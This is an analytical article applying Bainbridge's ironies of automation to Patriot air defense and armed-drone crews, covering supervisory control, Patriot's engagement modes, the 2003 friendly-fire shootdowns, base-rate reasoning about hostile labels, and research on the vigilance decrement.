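# Ironies of automation for the crews of automated weapons

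## Bainbridge's argument and the weapon crews it is applied to

The ironies of automation are problems that arise when a machine takes over most of a job and a person stays behind to watch it and step in if it fails. The name comes from a paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process can worsen the very difficulties for its human operator that the designer set out to remove. Researchers have since applied the argument to cockpits and cars. It also seems to fit the crews of automated weapons, both the soldiers at the consoles of air defense missile systems and the crews who fly armed drones from the ground. They spend most of their working time watching. Occasionally, and often with little warning, one of them has to judge whether the machine has made an error, and people can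 die if that judgment is wrong.

### The 1983 paper

Bainbridge's paper is five pages long, including references. It focuses on the process industries, where automatic controllers keep a continuous operation such as a chemical plant or a power station within its limits, but takes some examples from the flight deck. She drew on other people's studies of plant operators, pilots and watchkeepers and did not run an experiment herself. She also included a few anecdotes, such as one about an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

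Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, places Bainbridge's paper in the context of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators found that operator errors were among the causes, and managers, designers and regulators called for removing people from such systems altogether. Bainbridge was one of several researchers who explained why that would make matters worse. Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her paper by November 2016, compared with 564 for a 1980 paper by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry that had raised several of the same concerns about airliners.

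Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect. Her argument has six steps, though she did not number them.

1. **Designers automate what they can.** A designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable and inefficient will try to do without one. (Designers make errors too, Bainbridge adds, and those errors can be a major source of operating trouble.)
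2. **The operator keeps an arbitrary remainder.** What stays with the operator is whatever the designer could not think how to automate, often with little thought for how a person is to do it. Each such leftover is a residual task. Most of them come down to monitoring the automation or to takeover, the move from watching the machine to controlling or stopping what it does.
3. **Takeover needs manual and cognitive skill.** The operator must steady the process by hand and also work out what has gone wrong. That second job depends on a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build: operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.
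4. **Skill needs use.** An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Without practice the fine timing goes, and after a long spell of watching a former expert may perform like a novice. Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often, and an operator who has never run the plant by hand may not acquire it at all.
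5. **People are bad at monitoring for rare faults.** Attention to a display on which little happens fails after about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. There is also a deeper trouble. The computer has the job because it decides faster and on more factors than a person can, so no person can check its decisions one by one as it makes them.
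6. **The most successful automation may therefore need the greatest investment in training.** The less often a system needs its operator, the less practice the operator gets from the work itself.

These problems are worst in combination. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, but good automation has kept them out of practice. Bainbridge does not claim that plants ran better by hand, and she hedges her conclusion with a "perhaps" and a "may".

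Bainbridge's claims about designers describe a habit, which a careful design team can break by planning the operator's job as thoroughly as the machine's. Her claims about skill and attention concern people in general and can be tested by experiment. Her argument applies only where the operator is really needed to take over. If a process can stop itself cheaply and safely, she is content to let it.

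### Supervisory control

Engineers call the job that remains supervisory control. A machine performs the task, and a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan and a problem in space flight. A signal to a distant spacecraft takes minutes or hours to arrive, so controllers on the ground cannot steer it directly. Sheridan proposed leaving moment-to-moment control to an onboard computer while people on the ground made the larger decisions. Many systems with no such delay now work the same way. The operator instructs a computer, which runs the process and reports back, and the operator no longer handles the process directly. Sheridan listed five tasks for the operator: planning, teaching the computer by setting its modes and limits, monitoring it, intervening, and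 learning from what happened.

He also drew up a ten-step scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts on its own and ignores the operator. On the fifth step, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves. On the sixth, it allows the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. The two operating modes of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, closely match these steps. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

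Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes are one step apart on a scale of automation, but Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls the change between them a discontinuity. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who had by then worked with Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to stop a salvo of nuclear missiles at the edge of space. That logic gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement, the sequence from choosing a target to firing at it and seeing the result. If the crew is distracted, the system does not fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires at whatever the computer has selected.

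### Two crews on an ordinary shift

A Patriot battery's console crew, normally three soldiers, works in a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station and reports to a similar post at battalion level. The radar searches the sky, and the computer keeps a track of each object detected, which is a running record of its position, speed and assigned identity. The computer also classifies each object, for instance as an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. The operators watch the tracks and compare the computer's labels with reports from other units, the rules of engagement in force, and the results of identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, which are radio signals that a friendly aircraft answers with a coded reply. They also check the state of launchers and data links. On nearly every shift nobody fires. Major General Michael Vane, then the commander at Fort Bliss,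 the home of Army air defense, described the work in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane was speaking figuratively, but Hawley knew at once what he meant.

The crew of a large armed drone such as the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper consists of a pilot and a sensor operator, who sit side by side in a ground station that may be on a different continent from the aircraft. A separate team near the runway usually handles takeoff and landing. For most of the flight, the autopilot keeps the aircraft on its route or circling, while the pilot monitors fuel, weather, other traffic and the satellite link, and talks to the people who requested the mission. The sensor operator keeps the camera on a road, a house or a person, sometimes for hours. Intelligence staff elsewhere watch the same video and send questions. At the end of the shift, another crew takes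 over while the aircraft is still flying. If the crew is ordered to strike, the pilot releases the weapon and the sensor operator typically holds a laser on the target to guide it.

Drone crews and air defense crews both spend the day supervising, but the automation does different parts of their work. A drone's automation mostly handles the flying, while people still find the target and decide whether to shoot. An air defense system finds and sorts the targets itself, and in automatic mode it also shoots.

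### How the argument reached air defense

Patriot entered service in January 1984, within months of Bainbridge's paper. The Army's guidance at first told units not to use automatic mode, but that changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles that came in too fast for step-by-step human decisions. The Army came out of the war confident in the system. In 1992, Hawley was working at Fort Bliss on automation for air defense command posts, and reading the research on people and automation convinced him that the Army would run into trouble. By Hawley's account, he urged caution to the people who developed the system and its training, failed to persuade them, and wrote a paper to focus the discussion, which he left unpublished.

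He did put some of the case on record soon afterwards. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, a note for the Army Research Institute, cites Bainbridge, including her worry that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control. He also applied one of her observations to Patriot. Plant managers had tried to keep operators alert by making them fill in a log, and Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Hawley saw little difference between rote log entries and the key presses and switch actions that operators had to make in response to the machine's decisions in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. Few people have probably read the note, because the Institute released it only through two government document services.

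The note also shows how little direct evidence there was. Hawley based his case on research on industrial plants, aircraft and air traffic control, and he acknowledged that nobody knew how much involvement an air defense operator needed to stay aware of the situation and keep in practice. His team was building a simulator to find out, but the contract ended for lack of funds before they could finish it or run the experiments.

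The unpublished paper came back into use after Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley then worked, to examine the human side of the shootdowns, and the laboratory published *The Human Side of Automation* in March 2005, with Anna Mares and Cheryl Giammanco as co-authors. A warrant officer from the Army's own investigation told Hawley that the 1992 draft had predicted everything. That can't be confirmed from the published version, which cites research from 2003 and 2004 and draws on the findings of the official inquiries. The 1994 note is better evidence of what Hawley foresaw. In it he names the main dangers as skill decay and loss of situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next). He hardly mentions excessive trust in the machine, which he later counted among the chief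 causes of the 2003 shootings. Hawley's account needs to be checked against earlier documents in this way because he gave the warning, helped investigate the outcome and wrote the history.

Applying Bainbridge's argument to missile crews depends on Hawley and colleagues' claim that an air defense command post is a process control facility. Displays show the state of the equipment and the outside world, operators interpret them and decide what to do, their actions change the process, and the displays show the change. On that description, a missile crew and a refinery crew do the same job. The description is fair but incomplete, because its diagram puts the outside world and the state of the system in one box, with no separate place for an opponent.

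### Where a weapon is unlike a plant

Bainbridge expected the right answer to vary from one process to another, depending on factors such as the speed of change, the frequency of failure, the cost of shutting down and the qualities of the operator. She did not list an enemy, who can choose when to attack, study the crew and try approaches that no exercise included. Bainbridge already doubted that anyone could train operators for unknown faults on a simulator, and an opponent who tries to surprise the crew makes that harder. However, a long campaign with frequent attacks gives a crew the regular practice that operators of a smoothly running plant lack. Enemies also lead designers to automate more. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, describes how Patriot gradually drifted from manual to supervisory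 control as its designers added automation to cope with more sophisticated threats and more complicated airspace.

A weapon crew can also do harm either by firing or by holding fire. Firing at the wrong track may kill friendly aircrew or airline passengers, and holding fire on the right one may let a missile reach the people the crew is guarding, so more caution is not always safer. Hawley warns against trusting Patriot too much, but also against trusting it too little, because operators who insist on closely controlling every engagement could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. Like Bainbridge's plant operator, a missile crew has to decide whether the computer's behavior is acceptable, but the relative harm of the two errors changes from day to day, and the display does not show it.

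Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is easy and inexpensive. Other processes are harder because someone must keep them stable, and for failures that unfold within seconds she accepts only a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she writes, they should not build the process. An air defense battery under missile attack comes close to being such a process. Its crew can put the launchers on standby so that nothing fires, but this leaves whatever the battery protects undefended. The Air Force did something similar in 2003 when it barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley judged that this took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would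 have done. Drone crews are less constrained, because they can usually hold fire and keep circling unless troops on the ground are waiting for the strike. They still have to keep the aircraft flying, and Bainbridge herself used an aircraft in the air as an example of a process that nobody can simply switch off.

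## The tasks that automation leaves to the crew

Bainbridge claimed that operators keep whatever the designers could not automate. Patriot is a good test of this claim because a U.S. Army field manual, *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), sets out who does what at each stage of an engagement. It describes nine events, from searching for targets to judging whether the target has been destroyed. The manual predates the upgrades, begun in 1988, that let Patriot engage ballistic missiles, so it describes a fight against aircraft with the software of that time. The basic choice between the two modes was still the same in the Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997).

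### From detection to launch

Patriot's radar scans an assigned sector of sky. When it detects an object, the software opens a track and sets how often the radar checks it again. Operators can narrow the search or drop a track, but the Army told them that they should normally leave the sector unchanged, since any change could only reduce coverage. Versions of Patriot built to intercept missiles as well as aircraft also classify the object by type.

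Next the computer uses a points system to judge whether the object is friendly or hostile. A track gains points for friendly signs, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor or answering an IFF query. It loses points for hostile signs, such as entering a prohibited zone or jamming the radar. Every few seconds the computer turns the total into an identity, which may be friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. A valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military form of IFF, makes the track a "true friend" whatever its total. An operator can overrule the computer's identity. In the manual identification mode, every track starts as unknown and the operator assigns identities one by one. The switch for this mode is separate from the one that chooses between semi-automatic and automatic engagement.

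Whether the computer may engage a track automatically depends on the track's identity and the weapons control status, which higher headquarters sets. Under "weapons free" it may engage hostile and unknown tracks, and under "weapons tight" only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold" it engages nothing automatically, but an operator can still engage a hostile track by hand. Different parts of the sky can have different statuses.

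For each eligible track, the computer finds the most important defended place that the target threatens. It calculates the time left to launch by subtracting a Patriot missile's flight time from the time the target will take to reach that place. It then queues the tracks, mainly by the importance of the place threatened, and reviews the order every second.

Up to this point the computer does the same work in both modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator then selects a target, normally from the top of the queue, and presses the engage switch. In automatic mode the computer engages the target by itself after a review period, which someone has set beforehand at zero to thirty seconds. In both modes the computer then selects the launcher, reserves radar time to guide the missile, sends a last IFF query, and fires unless it receives a valid Mode 4 reply. The crew can still abort the missile in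 flight. The computer then assesses whether the target was destroyed, and the Army told operators not to correct that assessment unless they had definite information.

The 1987 manual calls automatic the preferred engagement mode because the Army expected future conflicts to be intense. This seems to conflict with Hawley's recollection that the first guidance to units was not to use it. Both could be true, since Patriot had been in service for three years by 1987, and Hawley remembers a school of thought in the Army that favored automatic mode from the start. If so, the Army's preference for automatic mode predated the 1991 war, and the success against Scuds strengthened it.

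### What remains

In automatic mode, people make much of the firing decision before the target appears. They enter the corridors and prohibited zones, the defended places and their priorities, the length of the review period, and the lowest angle at which the radar searches. Soldiers measure the position and alignment of the radar and launchers, write the figures on worksheets, and take them to the console, where an operator types them in. The computer will defend its own battery only if someone has listed it as a place to protect. A mistake in any of these entries may go unnoticed until it affects a track.

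During the fight, the crew has to decide the cases that the points system handles badly. Two batteries may report different identities for the same aircraft, and an operator at battalion must settle the conflict if the computers cannot. An aircraft labeled hostile may answer in Mode 3, an IFF mode that civil aircraft also use, and the operator may then have to relabel it as a friend. Some jammers send back false echoes, and an operator has to compare two traces on a screen to judge whether the radar is picking them up.

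Faulty inputs are harder to notice because the computer applies its rules to whatever data it has. For example, if the IFF equipment is out of order, the computer skips the last IFF query before launch and the engagement goes ahead. Someone in the shelter has to remember that this safeguard is missing and look for other evidence that the track is not a friend.

The crew also remains responsible for vetoing engagements. Under the 1987 manual, one operator starts and monitors engagements while the other makes sure that no friendly aircraft is engaged. Automatic mode leaves the first operator few engagements to start, but it does not reduce the second operator's task.

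Hawley and colleagues write that a set of leftover tasks is unreasonable if it gives the operator too much or too little to do, or if the tasks are so unrelated that the operator never forms a working picture of the whole process. They consider the second fault more insidious. Patriot's leftover tasks seem vulnerable to it, because typing in launcher positions, reading jamming traces and vetoing a launch have little in common except that the computer does not do them.

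Interviews with soldiers give some support for this. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, who ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Having to manage the settings and control fire at the same time ranked lowest, at 2.8. These soldiers apparently worried less about the amount of work than about not understanding the machine. However, the group was small, the rankings record opinion rather than performance, and they cannot show that disconnected tasks cause the poor understanding.

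### All or nothing

Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is mostly all-or-none and gives an operator few chances to influence an engagement. He presumably wants a crew to be able to let the computer do most of the work and still direct it as the situation changes.

The 1987 manual only partly supports him. It describes several ways to limit automatic fire. For example, a commander can put a weapons-hold zone over an area where friendly aircraft refuel, or exclude unknown tracks everywhere by ordering weapons tight. Operators can change these settings during a battle, but the settings apply to whole areas and classes of track. For a single track on its way to engagement, the crew can change the identity or order a hold, either of which amounts to a veto. The manual describes no setting that requires the crew's approval only when the points total is close to the threshold.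 In 2003, commanders who wanted a second look before the system fired had to put the launchers on standby. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, similarly concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy in that war and that its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets.

Hawley blames the design partly on its descent from Safeguard, an older defense against nuclear missiles. His only evidence for that descent is one engineer's remark, but his argument depends more on how different the two systems' jobs were. Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Few friendly objects would have been at the edge of space, and with nuclear warheads falling on the country, the risk of almost any mistaken shot would have been worth taking.

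Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly fighters, airliners, drones and enemy aircraft may share the sky and a damaged friendly aircraft can look much like an attacker. Hawley calls its engagement logic "brittle" in these conditions because it follows fixed rules and handles cases that don't fit them badly. Before Patriot entered service, his team's studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. He says the Army kept the mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

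### Checking a machine that decides faster

More points of influence would help only if the crew knew when to use them. As Bainbridge points out about monitoring, nobody can check each decision made by a computer that has the job because it decides better and faster. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

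For every target in the queue, a Patriot system's computer recalculates once a second where a missile launched now would meet the target, how long it would take to get there and whether hills would block the radar first. Nobody could redo those calculations at that speed. On the 1987 console, the displayed list did not reorder itself. A track number blinked when the order had changed, and the operator had to press a switch to see the new order.

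The argument is weaker where the crew has information that the computer lacks. An operator cannot improve on the computer's calculation of an intercept point, but may have heard over the radio that a fighter with a failed transponder is returning along a certain route. Hawley and colleagues similarly argue that people add little where the task can be fully specified, and more where it is unpredictable and ambiguous. In Hawley's diagram of a Patriot engagement, the radar detects and classifies the object, and people then apply outside information and context. That makes the monitoring task Bainbridge called impossible more feasible, provided that the outside information reaches the shelter and the operator understands the computer well enough to see what it has missed. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board found that Patriot's radar data could not be combined with data from other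 sensors on the battlefield.

### How far to believe a "hostile" label

For every track, it matters how common hostile objects are in the sky at the time. Suppose, using invented figures rather than Patriot's, that the computer correctly labels 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly labels 0.5% of all other tracks as hostile.

On a quiet day, 1 track in 1,000 is hostile. Out of 100,000 tracks, the computer catches 99 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly labels about 500 of the others (0.5%) as hostile. The crew therefore sees roughly 600 "hostile" labels, of which about 17% are right. During a heavy raid, half of the tracks are hostile. The computer catches 49,500 of the 50,000 hostile tracks and mislabels 250 of the others, so more than 99% of its "hostile" labels are right.

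If h is the share of tracks that are hostile, the chance that a "hostile" label is right is

0.99h / (0.99h + 0.005(1 − h)).

With these error rates, a label is more likely to be wrong than right whenever fewer than about 1 track in 200 is hostile. The computer is equally accurate on both days and the label looks the same on the screen, so the crew must judge whether it is a day when they should doubt the label or one when they should nearly always believe it. Safeguard's designers could assume the second kind of day. The 2003 war was closer to the first, since according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the Defense Science Board traced the shootings to the difficulty of tracking a single missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft.

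Patriot's designers did provide for this judgment, but crudely. An operator chooses one of three sets of values for the points system, for peacetime, for a period of rising alert or for war. The manual does not explain the sets in terms of probability, but the choice in effect determines how readily the computer classifies a track as hostile. It applies to every track, though, and a war can include many hours in which almost everything overhead is friendly.

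Firing may be justified even when a "hostile" label is probably wrong, because a missed attacker may kill many more people than a mistaken shot. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT, supposes that failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths and that shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If only 17% of labels are right, firing still leads to fewer deaths on average as long as a missed attacker would kill more than about five times as many people as a mistaken shot. But many attackers would do less damage than Bertuccelli supposes, and an airliner carries far more than ten people. The label doesn't include the chance of error or the harm an error would do, so the crew has to weigh both.

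### Work no crew could do

Crews would not necessarily do better without the automation. Despite his warnings, Hawley thinks that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a mass attack by ballistic missiles. He writes that even a single ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too fast for people to take a direct part in its details. Crews lose nothing by leaving this part of the job to the automation, because they could never have done it themselves.

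The U.S. Army also argued in a 1987 manual that automatic identification was faster, more reliable and more consistent than identification by hand, and that it freed operators to concentrate on unusual cases. That is plausible, since an operator who has to label every routine airliner has less time for unusual tracks. Hawley and colleagues describe a similar change in the work as a whole, from fighting one target at a time to managing a stock of missiles and launchers against an entire attack. An operator with more time can plan for the next raid or notice that one battery is running short of missiles. But the manual offers no measurements to show that operators use the time this way.

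The example of the two days also suggests that automatic mode is safest in a mass attack with few friendly aircraft in the air, when the crew has the least time to check labels and the least need to. Choosing a mode is much harder when friendly aircraft are returning through the same sky as incoming missiles, because the attack is fast enough to favor automatic mode but the mix of friendly and hostile tracks calls for caution.

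Hawley and colleagues use Sheridan's term "trading control" for the switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode, in which the operator hands the engagement over to the computer and may later take it back. Someone has to decide when to hand over control and when to take it back, usually from incomplete reports and before the first missile is in view. An operator who switches to automatic mode too late may be overwhelmed, while one who stays in it after the attack has ended leaves the computer able to fire when the sky is again full of friendly aircraft.

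## Watching a screen on which little happens

In his email describing boredom followed by panic, Major General Vane also asked, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" The director of Hawley's organization forwarded the email to him in 2004, the year after the shootings. Hawley interpreted the minute of panic as the crew's scramble to recover enough situation awareness to decide whether to intervene.

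Vane's question therefore covers two problems. A crew has to stay attentive through hours when nothing happens, and catch up quickly when something does. Psychologists have studied the first problem since the Second World War. Their main finding is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer of the rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, as a watch goes on.

### Mackworth's clock

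During the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and an observer on board watched a radar scope for the blips that would reveal them. The observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on tank crews, they missed more blips the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the practical aim was to find the best shift length for an airborne radar operator.

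Mackworth replaced the radar with a plain white surface on which a six-inch pointer moved in a circle, one step each second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, which the participant had to report. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or 1% of the steps. PsyToolkit, a website that offers a version of the test, puts it at just over half a percent. The two figures would agree if all 12 skips in each half-hour came within 20 minutes.

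Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then more gradually for the rest of the two hours. Those who rested recovered completely.

Two other groups did the two-hour watch with something added. One also had to listen for instructions by telephone, and after an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but performance improved sharply when the message arrived. The other group had a second display, which showed an aircraft entering a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this did not affect their performance.

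The telephone message both interrupted and encouraged the participants, so we can't tell from it which of these helped. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of about 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the benefit to the interruption. They report that Mackworth could also reduce or remove the decline by telling people how well they were doing, but that urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. The danger-zone result fits this explanation. If the same is true of missile crews, telling operators that an attack is likely will not by itself make them watch better.

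### Does watching fail after half an hour?

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that people can pay attention to a quiet display for no more than half an hour. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and must be left to an alarm.

A decade earlier, Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, had tried to measure the decline across 37 studies with simple visual signals. He plotted all the results against time on watch and found no pattern until he grouped the studies by how well people had detected signals at the start. On average, detection fell by about 10 percentage points. Half of that loss came within 15 minutes, and almost all of it within 35.

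On these figures, the decline ends after roughly half an hour. Mackworth compared half-hour periods, so his results could not show this, and Teichner complained that averaging results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes hid the steepest part of the curve. The average loss is also smaller than Bainbridge's wording suggests. An operator whose detection rate falls from 85% to 75% is less reliable but still watching effectively most of the time.

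Results varied widely around the average, though. In studies where people began by detecting at least 90% of signals, Teichner's curve seemed to level off near 70%. His average also excludes tests in which people had to spot a brief pause in a sweeping clock hand, because losses there were usually far greater. He attributed the extra loss to tired eyes.

Teichner considered the decline "more presumed than established", because few researchers had measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began. He had to use the best score from the first half-hour instead. This probably exaggerates the decline somewhat, since the best of several scores tends to be higher than later ones even if nothing has changed.

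More complicated displays give conflicting results. In one experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people watched three displays at once, and the decline was visible from the first signal. But Jack Adams and his associates found little or no decline when people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, though these people missed signals throughout. Adams was then doing vigilance research for the US Air Force, and *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) was his final report.

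Bainbridge's half-hour is therefore a fair estimate of how long most of the loss takes to occur on a simple display, but her word "impossible" is too strong. Her case for alarms holds without it, because a watcher who misses one signal in six from the first minute is already not good enough when a single missed fault can kill people.

### Two ways to miss a signal

A watcher's detection rate may fall because they have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or because they see signals as well as before but want more evidence before reporting one. The detection rate alone doesn't show which has happened. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, separates the two explanations.

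The theory assumes that every event makes an impression of some strength on the observer. Signals make stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap, so a weak signal can feel like a strong non-signal. The observer reports a signal whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. Let H be the hit rate, the share of signals reported, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of non-signals reported. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, sensitivity is

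d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the response criterion is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the observer separates signals from non-signals better. A higher c means that the observer is more reluctant to report one. (Many papers use another measure of the criterion, β, which under these assumptions equals e raised to the power d′ × c.)

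Suppose an operator detects 84% of signals at the start of a watch and 69% later (these figures are invented). At least three changes could cause that drop.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Later: stricter criterion | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Later: lower sensitivity | 69% | 6.7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later: not attending 18% of the time | 69% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.8 |

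A stricter criterion reduces false alarms along with hits, whereas lower sensitivity with an unchanged criterion increases false alarms. In the last row, the operator sees and judges as before but looks away or daydreams for part of the watch, and reports nothing during that time. The formulas then give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither has changed.

False alarms therefore distinguish the explanations, but most vigilance tasks produce very few. As *Beyond detection rate* points out, a false-alarm rate that starts near zero has little room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity. For example, an operator might make no false alarms on 1,000 non-signals in each half of a watch. Because z has no finite value for a rate of zero, analysts often count zero false alarms as half of one, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.05% in both halves. If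 hits fall from 84% to 69%, the calculated d′ falls from 4.3 to 3.8, even if the operator has only become more cautious.

### What causes the decline

Researchers have disagreed about this since they first applied the theory. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that only the criterion changed during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using the sweeping clock hand, reported that sensitivity fell. One difference between the experiments was that Mackworth's participants had to respond far more often.

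Raja Parasuraman later tested the effect of speed directly. Participants listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. Some had to pick out a tone inside a burst of noise, and others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms declined in both tasks at both speeds, as they would if people were becoming more cautious. Sensitivity fell only when the sounds came fast and people had to compare them from memory.

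On that evidence, an operator at a quiet air defense console should mainly become reluctant to report. However, a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found sensitivity losses in the great majority, including many in which Parasuraman's rule would not predict a loss. Only 26 of the conditions used slow events, so the analysis is weak evidence about a quiet console, although most of those 26 also showed a loss.

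Thomson and colleagues then argued that many such losses of sensitivity appear because there are too few false alarms to measure it properly. In their experiment, people watched a series of words for the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, the remaining words all named everyday objects. For the second group, they included creatures without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers counted every response. But when they compared targets only with these near-misses, which produced enough false alarms to measure, sensitivity held steady and the criterion became stricter. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artifacts occur, but don't think this justifies dismissing every reported loss of sensitivity.

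Three main explanations compete to say why any of this happens. The first says that signals prove rarer than the watcher expected. Practice sessions usually contain many more signals than the watch that follows, so people may start out expecting too many and then adjust. This can be a reasonable response. If p is the share of events that are signals, an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should set c at

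ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′.

With d′ at 3, an observer who expects one event in ten to be a signal should detect about 78% of signals. An observer who has learned that only one in a hundred is a signal should detect only 49%, while attending just as closely and making fewer mistakes overall. These figures apply when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad, the second observer should detect about 77%.

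Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which suggests that people adjust in the same direction, although they don't calculate this way. Participants at first reported more signals than there were, and their reports then fell toward the actual number. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another review, describes a related view in which lower motivation and effort make people more cautious. It also warns that sensitivity can stay the same while the criterion moves, so a study that counts only hits can't show which of the two changed.

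According to the second explanation, watching uses up attention faster than it recovers. This explains why rest helps and why, as *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports, people do worse when events come faster, even if the same proportion of them are signals. People also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, which give them no safe moment to relax. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted people during a visual watch and randomly gave some a complete rest and others a different vigilance task with letters and numbers. Any change of task should relieve boredom, but tired attention should need rest, and rest helped most.

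The third explanation is that there is too little to do, so the mind wanders. Mackworth's telephone call supports this, because one short message could hardly have restored a depleted supply of attention. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline, although these could also count as short rests. The steady performance on Adams's complicated displays is easier to explain by boredom than by depletion, but the rapid decline with three displays fits depletion better. One group of researchers found that adding mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returned.

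Recent statistical work has made mind-wandering easier to detect. If signals vary in strength, a watcher who has become less sensitive will mainly miss the weaker ones, while one who has stopped paying attention will miss even the most obvious. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment of this kind in which watchers became less sensitive, less willing to report a signal and more prone to lapses of attention. Another team applied the method to a large existing dataset and found that lapses accounted for what had looked like a fall in sensitivity.

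Klein and Feltmate doubt that one cause will explain every case, and the evidence supports them. The cause matters in practice because rest should help a tired crew, but a crew that has correctly learned that signals almost never come may be just as reluctant to report one after a break.

### From the laboratory to a real console

Researchers have disputed for decades whether these declines occur on real watches. Research on the problem began because the wartime observers were missing real submarines. But the experiments that followed differ from an air defense shift in ways that could exaggerate or understate the problem.

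Most participants were beginners. Teichner noted that they usually had a short practice followed by only one or two sessions, and that people miss considerably fewer signals with practice. In an experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people practiced over several hundred trials until they could recognize the target almost without effort, and their performance then stayed steady through the watch. Performance declined only in tasks that still required deliberate thought. Trained soldiers may therefore keep recognizing routine patterns well, but an unusual track that the computer has mislabeled requires deliberate thought.

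Other differences make real watches harder. Shifts last longer than experiments, some are at night, and lack of sleep speeds up the decline. Teichner also suspected, from his own experience as a participant, that motivation fell with each session, and a soldier may have sat through hundreds of shifts.

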